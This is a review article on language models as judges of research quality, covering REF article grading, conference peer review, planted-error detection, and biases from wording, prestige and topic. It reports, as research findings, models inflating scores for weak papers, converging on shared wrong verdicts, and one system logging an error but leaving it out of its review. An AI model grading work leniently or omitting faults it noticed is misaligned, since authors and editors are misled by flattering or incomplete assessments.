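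Averaging many answers may do little to separate articles when nearly all the answers are the same. When Gemini was given 58 articles as PDFs, 1,657 of its 1,740 answers were 3, which left only 83 other answers to distinguish the articles.

### Why low grades are rare

Langfeldt and colleagues offer two explanations for the shortage of low grades. One is that a low grade often depends on knowledge that isn't in the article. A human reviewer described one study's results as useful where the research was done but unlikely to matter elsewhere, while Gemini praised the same article for international excellence. Authors rarely write that their findings have only local interest, so a model that relies on the article will tend to miss this weakness.

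The other explanation is that models give high scores as encouragement, because people usually ask them for help improving their work. ChatGPT did suggest improvements without being asked, even for an article it gave the top score. But Gemini's reports were less positive in tone than ChatGPT's, and it still gave almost everything a 3, so the clustering doesn't depend on warm language. The study didn't test either explanation. The prompts contained no user opinion for the models to agree with, so if encouragement was the cause, it was leniency rather than sycophancy.

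### Larger samples and newer models

The REF deleted its grades for individual articles, so larger studies compare a model's scores with the average grade of the department that submitted each article. Thelwall and Yaghi (2025), in *In which fields can ChatGPT detect journal article quality?*, tested GPT-4o mini in all 34 REF fields and found correlations from 0.08 in philosophy to a high of 0.78. They sampled up to 100 articles from the highest-scoring departments in each field and up to 100 from the lowest-scoring, which produces higher correlations than an ordinary mix of articles would.

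The largest study is Thelwall's *In which fields do ChatGPT scores align more closely with research quality* (2026), which covers 107,212 articles and averages five answers for each. GPT-4o's scores correlated positively with the departmental grades in 33 of the 34 fields, and more strongly than long-term citation rates did in 21. The newer GPT-5 mini did better, and when Thelwall compared whole departments, it beat citations in 31 fields, with correlations of up to 0.905. Averaging over many articles cancels out errors about individual ones, so that figure doesn't show that GPT-5 mini can grade a single article nearly as accurately.

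Using departmental grades as a stand-in for the quality of individual articles can make a model look worse than it is, because good departments also submit ordinary work. In clinical medicine, Thelwall, Jiang and Bath (2025), in *Estimating the quality of published medical research with ChatGPT*, found a correlation of only 0.134, but they calculated that even perfect scores would reach just 0.226. The grades can also make a model look better than it is. Strong departments may favour certain topics, methods and writing styles, and a model could score well by recognising these without judging the individual article.

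### Reputation and authors' claims

Thelwall himself raised a related objection in 2024. ChatGPT might have learned during training that some articles had attracted attention online or appeared in respected journals, and could then recognise them from their abstracts.

Langfeldt and colleagues reply that models don't seem to retain such facts about individual articles, including who wrote them and where they appeared. A test with discredited research supports this. According to The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles*, Thelwall's team asked ChatGPT to evaluate 217 retracted or disputed articles 30 times each, and it did not flag the problems. A model that had retained information about each article's reputation should have flagged some of these problems. The result also shows that asking 30 times does not correct every error.

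The reply doesn't cover cases where the prompt itself reveals reputation. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) cites an experiment in which GPT-4o mini gave identical manuscripts lower scores when they named less prestigious institutions.

Another possibility is that the model mainly repeats what authors claim about their own work. Thelwall suspected this after reading ChatGPT's reports in his first study, so he took a rejected article that he would have graded 1.5* and changed two words throughout so that it compared humans and squirrels as authors of surgery research. ChatGPT gave it 4* and praised its rigorous methodology. When he asked separately whether squirrels can write journal articles, it said they can't. This is a single case, but it shows that a model can have relevant knowledge and fail to use it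 in a review.

Kousha and Thelwall looked for a similar pattern in about 99,000 REF articles. Around 17% of the abstracts contained a phrase such as "the first time" or "a novel approach", and these scored about 0.1 of a grade higher on average. In most fields the gap was widest for originality. The phrases may be accurate, since original research is more likely to be described that way, so the study doesn't show that the wording raised the scores. In an earlier paper, *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026), they found that longer and more complex abstracts also tended to score higher, and that in many fields this link was stronger for ChatGPT's scores than for the departmental REF grades.

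### Preferences for certain topics

For *Do Large Language Models Favour Any Research Topics?*, Thelwall (2026) had two downloadable models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, grade 73,489 articles from 15 health and life science journals. He averaged five answers for each article and compared the words in the higher-scoring and lower-scoring halves. For GPT-OSS, "virus" appeared in 8.7% of the higher half and 3.2% of the lower half, while "questionnaire" appeared in 1.8% of the higher half and 5.3% of the lower. Articles about genes and cells also tended to score well, while those about patients and students tended to score badly. The topic differences also appeared within single journals, so differences in journals' standards can't fully explain them.

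The study has no expert scores for these articles, so it can't show whether the models were biased against questionnaires or whether the questionnaire studies were weaker. Human REF assessors have also tended to give lower grades to education and qualitative research.

Thelwall's stronger argument comes from disagreement between the models. Compared with Gemma, GPT-OSS gave relatively higher scores to virus research and lower ones to machine learning. If two models differ systematically in how they score a topic, at least one must be biased. But part of the difference may arise because GPT-OSS spreads its scores more widely. When scoring from abstracts, its averages for the 15 journals covered a range of 0.48 of a grade, compared with 0.38 for Gemma, so if both models rated a topic highly, GPT-OSS would tend to look biased towards it. Combining different models could cancel some of their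 separate preferences, but not the many they share.

### Telling the model which side to take

A prompt can also create a bias. In *Can ChatGPT be a good follower of academic paradigms?* (2026), Thelwall, Schroeder and Dhanda collected 1,490 sociology articles from eight pairs of rival schools of thought, such as Marxist sociology and cultural sociology. GPT-4o mini graded each article five times in each of five roles:

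- a neutral assessor
- a follower of the article's own school
- a follower of that school who also opposed its rival
- a follower of the rival school
- a follower of the rival school who also opposed the article's school.

Followers of an article's school scored it only slightly higher than neutral assessors did. Opposition had a larger effect, and for 14 of the 16 schools, the lowest average score came from the role that followed the rival school and opposed the article's own.

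ChatGPT had chosen the pairs of rival schools and written the database searches for articles, but the searches were inaccurate. When Thelwall checked 200 articles, only about two-thirds belonged to the intended school and nearly a quarter to its rival. The team therefore ran a second study with 3,940 articles and better searches, which were right for 87% of a sample. In the new prompts, the team described each school's beliefs without naming it and told the model to "attach less value" to the other side instead of opposing it. The role that valued the article's school less still gave the lowest average for seven of the ten schools. One of the largest drops came when a model told to believe in objective measurement graded research from a school that denies any neutral standpoint.

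These results show that telling the model what it believes can change its grade for the same abstract. They don't measure sycophancy, because an assigned role is an instruction rather than a user's opinion. The written reports never seemed to give the school of thought as the reason for a low grade, so someone who read only the report would see no sign that the role had affected the grade.

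## Scores for conference papers that people have already reviewed

Machine-learning conferences provide more detailed scores than the REF, which left Thelwall's larger studies with only departmental averages. ICLR, the source of the plans in *SoundnessBench*, publishes each reviewer's score even for papers it rejects, so researchers can compare a model's score with those of several people who read the same full paper. In these comparisons, many older models gave higher scores than the reviewers did, and some used only a narrow range. Several of the newest models give lower scores than people do but still use little of the scale.

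### Three measures that can disagree

Researchers summarise such comparisons in different ways, and a model can do well on one measure and badly on another.

- The average gap is the model's score minus the people's score, averaged over all papers. A positive gap means inflation.
- The correlation shows how closely the model's scores rise and fall with the people's. It ignores inflation.
- The slope is how many points the model's score rises, on average, when the people's score rises by one.

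Suppose people give four papers 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and two judges score the same papers.

| | People | Inflating judge | Shuffling judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper A | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Paper B | 4 | 6.5 | 8 |
| Paper C | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Paper D | 8 | 7.5 | 6 |
| Average gap | | +1.75 | 0 |
| Correlation | | 1 | 0 |
| Slope | | 0.25 | 0 |

The inflating judge ranks all four papers correctly but would accept every one of them with a pass mark of 6. Paper A gains 4 points and paper D loses half a point, because a flat slope combined with a high average helps weak papers most. The shuffling judge's scores are useless even though their average gap is zero.

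A slope well below 1 is normal even between two people, because of how it relates to the correlation:

slope = correlation × (spread of the model's scores / spread of the people's scores)

If two reviewers' scores are equally spread out and correlate at 0.2, one reviewer's scores rise on average by 0.2 points for each point in the other's. A flat slope therefore counts against a model only if it is flatter than a second reviewer's would be.

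### Leniency towards weak papers

*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML, another large machine-learning conference. The researchers used each review's vocabulary to estimate how much of it a language model had written, and counted the review as assisted if the estimate was above 15%. When an ICLR paper had both kinds of review, the scores in the assisted reviews were about a quarter of a point higher on a 10-point scale.

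They then sorted the papers by quality, using one randomly chosen human review of each, and compared only the remaining reviews. They kept the two sets separate because some papers get a low score from a harsh reviewer, and if that score were used for both sorting and comparing, any other judge would look generous. Among papers rated 3 or lower in the review used for sorting, assisted reviews were still 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the others. The difference shrank to about zero for better papers. Assisted reviews had also seemed to favour papers written with AI help, mostly because such papers are more common among weak submissions, which get higher scores in assisted reviews.

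People who use a model to write reviews might be more lenient even without one. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports a randomised experiment at ICML 2026 that avoids this problem. The conference banned some reviewers from using language models and allowed others limited help, and the policy had almost no effect on scores. The comparison is weaker because 22.5% of the banned reviewers who answered a survey admitted using a model. Even so, the result makes it less certain that the models caused the leniency in assisted reviews.

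Sharma, Joachims and Dean had GPT-4o review 540 ICLR papers from 2025, using the conference's guidelines and no instruction to be lenient or harsh. It scored papers without detectable AI help 1.6 points higher than people did, and papers with detectable AI help 2.2 points higher. Nearly all its ratings were between 6 and 7, whatever the quality of the paper, and they exceeded people's ratings most for the weakest papers. An earlier study of more than 1,400 ICLR and NeurIPS papers also found that models overrate weak submissions more than strong ones.

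The same model was harsh as an area chair, the person at these conferences who reads a paper's reviews and recommends whether to accept it. Given the actual reviews of 230 papers, GPT-4o accepted 44 of the 107 that the conference had accepted, and none of the others. Its leniency in the other role therefore didn't come from a general tendency to approve. It may have been harsh as an area chair because it didn't know how conferences use their scales. For example, ICLR labels a score of 8 "Accept", but people treat it as a sign of a very good paper.

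### Differences between model families

Inflation also varies widely between models. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compared scores from 12 models with those from human reviewers for 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B scored papers 1.5 to 2.4 points higher than people did, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 scored the ICLR papers about half a point lower than people did, and its smaller version, GPT-5.4 mini, scored papers lower than people did at all three conferences. Most of the other models inflated their scores.

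Models may inflate scores more on an ordinary mix of submissions than these gaps suggest. The conference had accepted about three-quarters of the ICLR 2025 papers in the sample, far more than its usual share, and a model that mainly overrates weak papers will show a smaller gap on such a sample.

The two extremes match the results for research plans, where Llama 3.3 was the most lenient of the 12 models and GPT-5.4 the strictest.

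### Telling accepted papers from rejected ones

A model that scores papers too high may still rank them well. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) tested this in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* with 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. ICLR had accepted 100 of them as talks, which it gives to very few papers, and 100 as posters, the usual form of acceptance, and had rejected the other 100. They matched the three groups by topic so that a model couldn't do well just by favouring popular subjects, which was a concern with the journal tiers. The table shows median ratings out of 10.

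| Judge | Rejected | Poster | Talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers, averaged for each paper | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. Gemini's scores were about two points higher than the other two models' but still separated accepted papers from rejected ones, so its main fault was a low threshold for high scores. None of the models rated talks significantly higher than posters. People did, but they had an advantage because the conference used their ratings to decide which papers got talks. Gong and colleagues found that prompted models had the same weakness in telling strong pitches from exceptional ones.

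Correlations with human reviewers' scores are usually modest, for models and people alike. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) used 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, the reviewing system for the main conferences on language technology. Scores from two people who reviewed the same paper correlated at 0.26. Six models' scores correlated with human scores at between 0.17 and 0.28 when averaged over five prompts, and at between 0.29 and 0.39 with each model's best prompt.

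Those figures overstate how well the models did, because the team compared each model's score with whichever human review was closest to it and picked the best prompts after seeing the results. The models may therefore have been somewhat worse than a second reviewer.

The models' errors are even less reassuring, because always answering 2.5 on the five-point scale would have come closer to the average human score. That answer would have missed by 0.68 points, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4 with its best prompt, 0.76 for GPT-5.4 on average, and 1.10 for Llama 3.3. The reported error for people is only 0.25, but this is probably too low. It falls to 0.04 for rejected papers because most of them had only one reviewer, who had nobody to disagree with.

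A prompt can remove much of the score inflation without improving the ranking. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (Qin, Jie and colleagues, 2026) tested ten prompts with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 7,083 submissions to ICLR 2024.

| Prompt | Average gap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Without advice on selectivity | +1.46 | 0.377 |
| With area chairs' advice, including to pick the lower rating when undecided | +0.20 | 0.387 |
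| With past score patterns and an order to lower most ratings by about a point | +0.05 | 0.321 |

The advice on selectivity brought DeepSeek's average close to the human average and barely changed its ranking. The instruction to lower most ratings brought the average closest but made the ranking worse. These results are evidence that wording milder than Ho and colleagues' strict prompt can put the threshold in roughly the right place, but not that such prompting helps the model tell better papers from worse ones.

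### Eight models on one panel

If one model's scores agree with reviewers' scores about as well as a second person's do, several models might work well as a panel. In *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, Mueller, Yuxiang Wei and others (2026) tested this on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. The panel had up to eight models from different families: Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi.

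Each model's scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as another human reviewer's did, and Kimi K3's agreed best. All eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's.

The formula for averaging Thelwall's repeated answers has a counterpart for panels. If ρ is now the correlation between two judges' errors, k equally accurate judges are worth this many fully independent ones:

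effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Suppose the errors of any two people have a correlation of 0.1 and the errors of any two models a correlation of 0.3. Three people are then equivalent to 3 / 1.2 = 2.5 independent judges, and eight models to 8 / 3.1 = 2.6. Extra models would add little, because no number of them can be equivalent to more than 1 / 0.3, or 3.3, independent judges.

The problem also occurs outside peer review. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine models were worth only 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes on three other judging tasks, while panels of people were worth an estimated 4.0 to 5.8. Using models from different companies doesn't solve it either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Garg, 2025) reports that, among more than 350 models tested, the larger and more accurate ones had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

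Mueller's team also compared the contents of the reviews and found that the eight models, even when pooled, missed 33–47% of the weaknesses people had raised. Some of these may have been mistaken or trivial complaints, and the measure doesn't count valid problems that only the models identified. People also overlook much of what other reviewers raise. But some of the models' omissions are probably systematic. Li, Xiong and colleagues tested 12 models, and nearly all devoted a smaller share of their criticism to unclear writing than people did. Many also criticized papers more for leaving out details needed to repeat the work. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez found that models' reviews more often called for comparisons with other methods, while people's reviews more often discussed how much computation methods required.

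Human reviewers can correct one another after the first round. Authors answer the criticisms in a rebuttal, the reviewers discuss the paper, and the area chair makes a recommendation. Mueller's team put the models through all these stages and compared the results with the human records. The models' shared errors persisted to the end. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), reading one another's reviews brought the models' ratings closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

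Changing a score after a rebuttal isn't necessarily sycophancy, since the author may have answered the criticism. Human reviewers also move towards consensus, although Sharma, Joachims and Dean cite research in which 75–81% of human reviews stayed unchanged. The worry about the models is that they came to agree more without becoming more accurate.

The last stage used nine models as area chairs. Newsroom America reports that all nine contradicted the conference's real decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read human ones. For one rejected paper, all nine recommended acceptance after reading the AI reviews, but most recommended rejection after reading the human reviews. The comparison favours human reviews because the real area chairs based their decisions on them. It still shows that a unanimous vote by nine models is weak evidence that a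 decision is right.

Mueller's team tried six remedies, including using a more varied set of models, pointing out weaknesses the models had missed, and telling them not to conform. No remedy both made the models' judgments independent and improved the panel's scores. The team considers AI reviews useful for raising concerns but advises against letting a panel of models score papers without a person involved.

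### What a conference decision can certify

A model that matches a conference's decisions can predict what committees will do, but that doesn't show it can tell whether a paper is correct, new or important. Committees also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any judge can match them. In the NeurIPS experiments, each committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted, and *Decision System Engineering* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.55 to 0.59 between two NeurIPS committees' average scores. If the rest is random disagreement, a judge who knew exactly what the committees' scores have in common would reach a correlation of only about 0.75 with one committee, the square root of 0.57.

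Recent decisions also partly reflect the influence of language models. Sharma, Joachims and Dean estimate that language models had substantially altered 27% of reviews in the latest ICLR they studied, and up to 49% of the area chairs' reports in 2025. Agreement between a model's scores and these decisions may therefore partly reflect similarity to other models' output.

A model can also agree with past decisions because it remembers a paper's success, which can distort results. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, found that Claude Opus 4.6 accepted all 11 of the already decided papers it claimed to recognise, when about five would have been expected.

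### Are the newest models still lenient?

Guo tested 20 models in November 2026 on submissions to ICLR 2027, before the conference had made its decisions, so the models could not have remembered them. The models read the main text and filled in the official form, with a rating from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). In the usual prompt, Guo told them that most submissions are not accepted and that they should neither inflate nor deflate their scores. Guo also ran four of the models without that sentence. The table shows how often each model gave an accepting rating (3 or 4).

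| Judge | With the warning | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 82% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 12% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% | 92% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% | 29% |
| Human reviewers | 31% | |

Neither of the two later models was lenient, even without the warning. OpenAI's models from every generation accepted between 0% and 29% of papers with the warning. The table covers only 22 to 24 papers, but acceptance also dropped in larger random samples, by 52 points for Opus on 183 papers and by 53 points for Gemini on 60. On this task, the newest models are generally no more lenient than people, and several are much stricter.

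Telling the models that about 30% of papers are accepted, and to rate accordingly, left Opus 5.5 at 12% and Opus 4.6 at 92%. Similar advice worked on DeepSeek but had almost no effect on Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 isn't always lenient, though. In Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's test, which used other papers and another prompt, its median rating for rejected papers was the same as people's.

The two versions of Opus ranked papers fairly similarly. Guo also asked each model to estimate a paper's percentile among all submissions. On 57 papers, the percentiles from Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 correlated at 0.73, although their acceptance rates differed by 44 percentage points, so the versions differed mostly in their threshold for acceptance. On 99 papers, Opus 5.5's percentiles correlated at 0.44 with the average rating from two human reviewers, while a third reviewer's ratings correlated with that average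 at 0.23. The margin of error on the difference between these two correlations just includes zero.

The models' scores still cluster in the middle of the scale after the change in threshold. The 20 models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of their 475 reviews, while people used the ends of the scale in 12 of 72. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave scores on the rejecting side to 16 of 20 papers that had won awards at major conferences and that it didn't recognise, and agreeableness can't explain errors like that.

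Percentiles capture some of the detail that ratings lose. When Guo paired accepted and rejected papers from ICLR 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol rated the accepted paper higher 49% of the time, counting ties as half, which is no better than guessing. It gave the accepted paper a higher percentile 66% of the time. A researcher who wants to know which of several drafts is strongest would do better to ask for percentiles than for ratings.

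To find the source of the new strictness, Guo also removed every score and recommendation from the models' reviews and had models rate what was left. Opus 5.5's criticisms led to lower ratings than Opus 4.6's, even when GPT-6.1 Sol did the rating. Opus 5.5 also listed more weaknesses, with a median of 27 per paper against 12 for Opus 4.6, and GPT-6.1 Sol found that the papers' text supported most of each model's criticisms.

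Opus 4.6 had accepted 82% of the papers in its own reviews. When it was given only the criticisms and comments from those reviews, without the scores, it accepted 36%, and when it was given the paper as well, it accepted 64%. A list of faults looks worse without the paper, so the 36% probably exaggerates how negative the reviews were. But the gap between 64% and 82% fits Ho and colleagues' suspicion that models identify weaknesses and then give them too little weight. The tests don't show what Anthropic or Google changed in training, so the stricter verdicts could come from models being less agreeable or just looking for more faults.

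## Papers altered on purpose: planted errors and changed wording

When a model's scores differ from people's, it is unclear who is right. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing one thing in a paper and showing a model both versions. Because they know what changed, they don't need anyone's opinion of the paper. A good judge should notice a planted error, but should give the same verdict if only the wording or the authors' institutions changed. Models often miss the errors, and many change their verdicts when the wording changes.

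### Harsh reviewers that miss the flaw

For *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) collected 200 articles published that year in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and had four models review each one blind. Of the 800 reviews, 605 (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. One model did so for 17.5% of the articles and another for all of them. Hamroun then planted one methodological or statistical flaw in each article. The worst model found 17.0% of the flaws and the best found 60.5%.

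A harsh reviewer can be as poor at telling good papers from bad as a lenient one. Suppose a lenient judge passes 95% of the original articles and 90% of the flawed copies, while a harsh judge passes 10% of the originals and 5% of the copies. Both judges have the same signal detection score (d′), about 0.36. The model that recommended major changes to every article is the extreme case, because an editor learns nothing from a recommendation that never varies. Its written comments could still be useful if they identify the flaw.

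Hamroun concludes that the models object to good papers (low specificity) and miss real flaws (low sensitivity). The evidence for low sensitivity is stronger, because Hamroun knew where the flaws were, whereas publication in a leading journal doesn't prove that a request for revision is wrong. Leading journals rarely accept a first draft unchanged, so a referee who assumes that an article is a first draft has good reason to expect major revisions. Published work also contains mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes an AI agent that tried to reproduce calculations from 111 published computational-physics papers and raised substantive concerns about roughly two-fifths of them.

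These doubts can't explain why the models disagree, though. If one model recommends major changes to 17.5% of the articles and another recommends them for 100% of the same articles, at least one model's threshold is wrong.

### Which errors models find

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Each altered copy had up to four errors: a mathematical mistake, a wrong number, a misreported citation and a general problem such as an abstract that contradicts the text. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a number that differs in the second decimal place, to blatant, such as percentages that add up to more than 100. The team also had the models review unaltered copies to see how often they flagged things that weren't wrong.

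The table shows the share of errors that three models found in the astrophysics papers. The short prompt is one sentence asking for a journal referee's report, and the detailed prompt has 978 lines of instructions on what to check.

| Model | Citations, short | Numbers, short | Mathematics, short | General, short | All errors, short | All errors, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22.2% | 80.0% | 73.8% | 66.7% | 60.5% | 61.3% |
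| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.3% | 55.8% | 32.5% | 48.8% | 36.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.4% | 13.3% | 2.4% | 26.7% | 11.9% | 37.3% |

The choice of model mattered most, but the detailed prompt tripled Gemini's detection rate. Gemini could therefore find many errors that it missed when simply asked for a review. This is more encouraging than the result from *SoundnessBench*, where a strict prompt made models reject more plans without separating sound from unsound ones any better. Telling a model what to check seems to work better than telling it to be tough. False alarms could offset some of the benefit because their rate varied with the prompt, but the rate stayed below 10% for most of the 12 systems in the study.

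Misreported citations were hard to catch because a model without the cited paper has to rely on what it learned in training. The team's own system, Skepthical, downloads the cited papers and found 46.7% of these errors in astrophysics, while no other system found more than 26.7%. It did not have this lead in machine learning, where the models' training seems to have covered the literature better.

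Older models did much worse. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two downloadable models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, on 145 errors in 55 submissions to ICLR 2026. Each error contradicted something else in the paper, so an attentive reader could catch it. A review counted as finding an error only if it identified where the error was and what was wrong.

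With an ordinary prompt, the two models found 12.1% of the errors. With a prompt to check the abstract's numbers against the results and the claims about figures against the images, they found 22.2%. Alharbi didn't try this second prompt on unaltered papers, so we don't know how many false alarms it causes. But simply making more complaints would rarely identify the right mistake in the right place by luck.

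With the ordinary prompt, neither model detected any reversed trends, such as a claim that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Giving the models the figures reduced the number of errors they found and raised Qwen's scores by 0.5 to 0.9 points out of 10. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway. The models also rated even clearly rejected papers at about 7, so they were both lenient and poor at detecting errors.

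People miss most planted errors too. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites one trial in which 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% missed that the results didn't support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine errors. The errors and papers differed from those in the tests of models, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. Still, a model that finds a third of planted errors may be no worse than an ordinary reviewer, and GPT-5.5 may be better.

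### Omissions, overclaims and unreported errors

Some kinds of flaw are much harder for models to catch than others. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested frontier models and two commercial reviewing tools on finding them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. A reader can spot a wrong number by comparing it with another number, but has to know what a good study would report to notice an omission.

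Language models, including newer ones, also struggle to spot exaggeration in ordinary prose. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of open-source models, tested 11 models on 200 papers with 717 known issues. The average model found 50% of the issues in formal results but only 35% of the places where the text claimed too much. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best and found every known issue in 92 of the papers, while no other model did so in more than 49. People who ask a chatbot about a research idea usually describe it in prose, with no formal results to check, so this weakness probably affects them more than the averages suggest.

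Pooling helped in that test as well, since the 11 models together found 90% of the issues. Pooling criticisms works better than averaging scores from several models, because the list grows whenever one model notices something the others missed. But the pooled list also includes every model's false alarms, which Litvak didn't count, so an author might have to read many mistaken complaints to find the 93 real errors.

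A model can also detect an error and leave it out of its review. Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) built a reviewing system, *ProReviewer*, that keeps a log while it examines a paper. They tested it on 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. Its reviews listed the error as a weakness in 27% of cases, compared with 15–21% for three systems that relied on prompting a much larger model. Its log contained some of the errors that its reviews left out. *ProReviewer* had extra training for the task, so an ordinary chat assistant may behave differently.

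Finding planted errors is only part of judging research. Many of these errors are contradictions between two parts of a paper, and catching them takes careful checking more than a sense of what makes a good study. In research plans, GPT-5.4 caught nearly all the planted mismatches but far fewer of the flaws that were already there. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026), a study of finance and accounting papers, cites a 2023 experiment in which a model found about half of the errors planted in short papers but was wrong more often than right about which of two abstracts was better. In the study's own test on 41 accounting papers, a model's correctness scores predicted publication in a top journal within two years, but its originality and significance scores did not.

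### Changing the authors' institutions

Alharbi also gave the models the same papers with no authors named, with authors at highly ranked universities, and with authors at small institutions that don't exist. Qwen's average score was 7.43 without names, 7.44 with the highly ranked universities and 7.38 with the invented institutions. Pixtral's scores varied just as little, and neither kind of institution had a clear effect on how many errors the models found.

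This is reassuring, but the scores are a weak test of prestige bias. These two models gave almost every paper about the same rating, whatever its quality, so their ratings may not respond to prestige either. The lack of an effect on error detection is therefore the more useful result. The low-prestige institutions were also fictitious, and a real university with a modest reputation might have a different effect.

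Other models do seem to respond to prestige, as GPT-4o mini did in the experiment that Kousha and Thelwall cite. *Style over Substance?* (Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cites another study that found biases related to affiliation, seniority and publication history. Affiliation bias probably depends on the model, and Alharbi's result applies only to the two models tested.

### Confident and hedged wording

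Macharla Vasu and colleagues tested how wording affects models' reviews. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 submissions to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted, once in a confident style and once in a hedged style, with instructions to keep every claim, number and citation. For example, the hedged version changed "is challenging" to "appears challenging". Six models then reviewed each version separately and rated it out of 10.

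| Reviewer | Original | Confident | Hedged | Confident version scored higher | Hedged version scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.55 | 3.62 | 3.48 | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.68 | 4.58 | 4.17 | 40% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.29 | 4.74 | 4.52 | 36% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 7.12 | 7.24 | 6.73 | 52% | 9% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 8.02 | 8.02 | 7.71 | 36% | 10% |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.28 | 6.12 | 5.34 | 55% | 19% |

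All six models preferred the confident version and gave it higher marks for soundness, significance and evidence, although the experiments were the same. Sonnet accepted 21.0% of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8% only in their hedged version. Average scores differed modestly, by 0.1 to 0.8 points.

The models mainly penalized hedging. The hedged versions had 13.6 hedging words per thousand, against 1.5 in the originals and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the hedged versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions above the originals, and two scored them below. In a further test with GPT-5.5, Sonnet and Gemini, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered their scores, but so did adding emphatic words to the hedged versions. Few real papers hedge as heavily as these rewrites, so wording probably affects ordinary scores less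 than those in the table.

One defense of the models is that hedging is informative. Researchers who write that their results "may" support a claim are usually less sure of it, and a reviewer could reasonably take that into account. Some rewrites also weakened what the paper said. In the team's published example, a method for altering papers while "preserving" their content became one "seeking to preserve" it, which suggests that it might fail. The hedged versions scored lowest of all the rewrites on an automatic check of factual consistency, though partly because hedging itself lowers the score.

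This reply explains some of the effect, but a reviewer should still base a mark for evidence mostly on the experiments. Unclear writing doesn't fully explain the effect either, because Gemini, Gemma and Qwen rated the hedged papers about as clear as the confident ones but still gave them lower marks for soundness.

The models did not react to every change of style. The team also rewrote the papers in English typical of native and of non-native speakers, with both versions grammatical. Overall scores were nearly identical. Four models rated the native-style versions slightly higher on clarity, where a difference is reasonable. When the team told the models to give weight to style, GPT-5.5 preferred the native-style version 6.8 times as often as the other, so the versions differed enough for a biased reviewer to notice.

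Human reviewers may have similar weaknesses. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment that found preliminary evidence that people rate the same abstract lower when it is written in non-native English. No people reviewed the hedged papers, so it is unclear whether human reviewers would have marked them down less than the models did.

### Papers written by models

Language models write in their own style, and model reviewers may prefer it. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek models to write a paper from the keywords of each of 100 papers that people had submitted to ICLR. Three models then reviewed both the submitted and the generated papers.

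| Reviewer | Average, human-written | Average, model-written | Human-written paper scored higher | Model-written paper scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 | 5.77 | 19% | 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 | 5.86 | 19% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 | 5.79 | 29% | 43% |

The model-written papers reported experiments that nobody had run. DeepSeek predicted the results, and the team capped each improvement at the one reported in the matching human paper, so that the invented papers couldn't do better by claiming bigger gains. The scores show that a paper with no research behind it can do as well as real work, or slightly better, when a model judges it from the text. They don't show that the models failed to detect invented data, because a reviewer can't be expected to know from the text alone that the experiments are imaginary.

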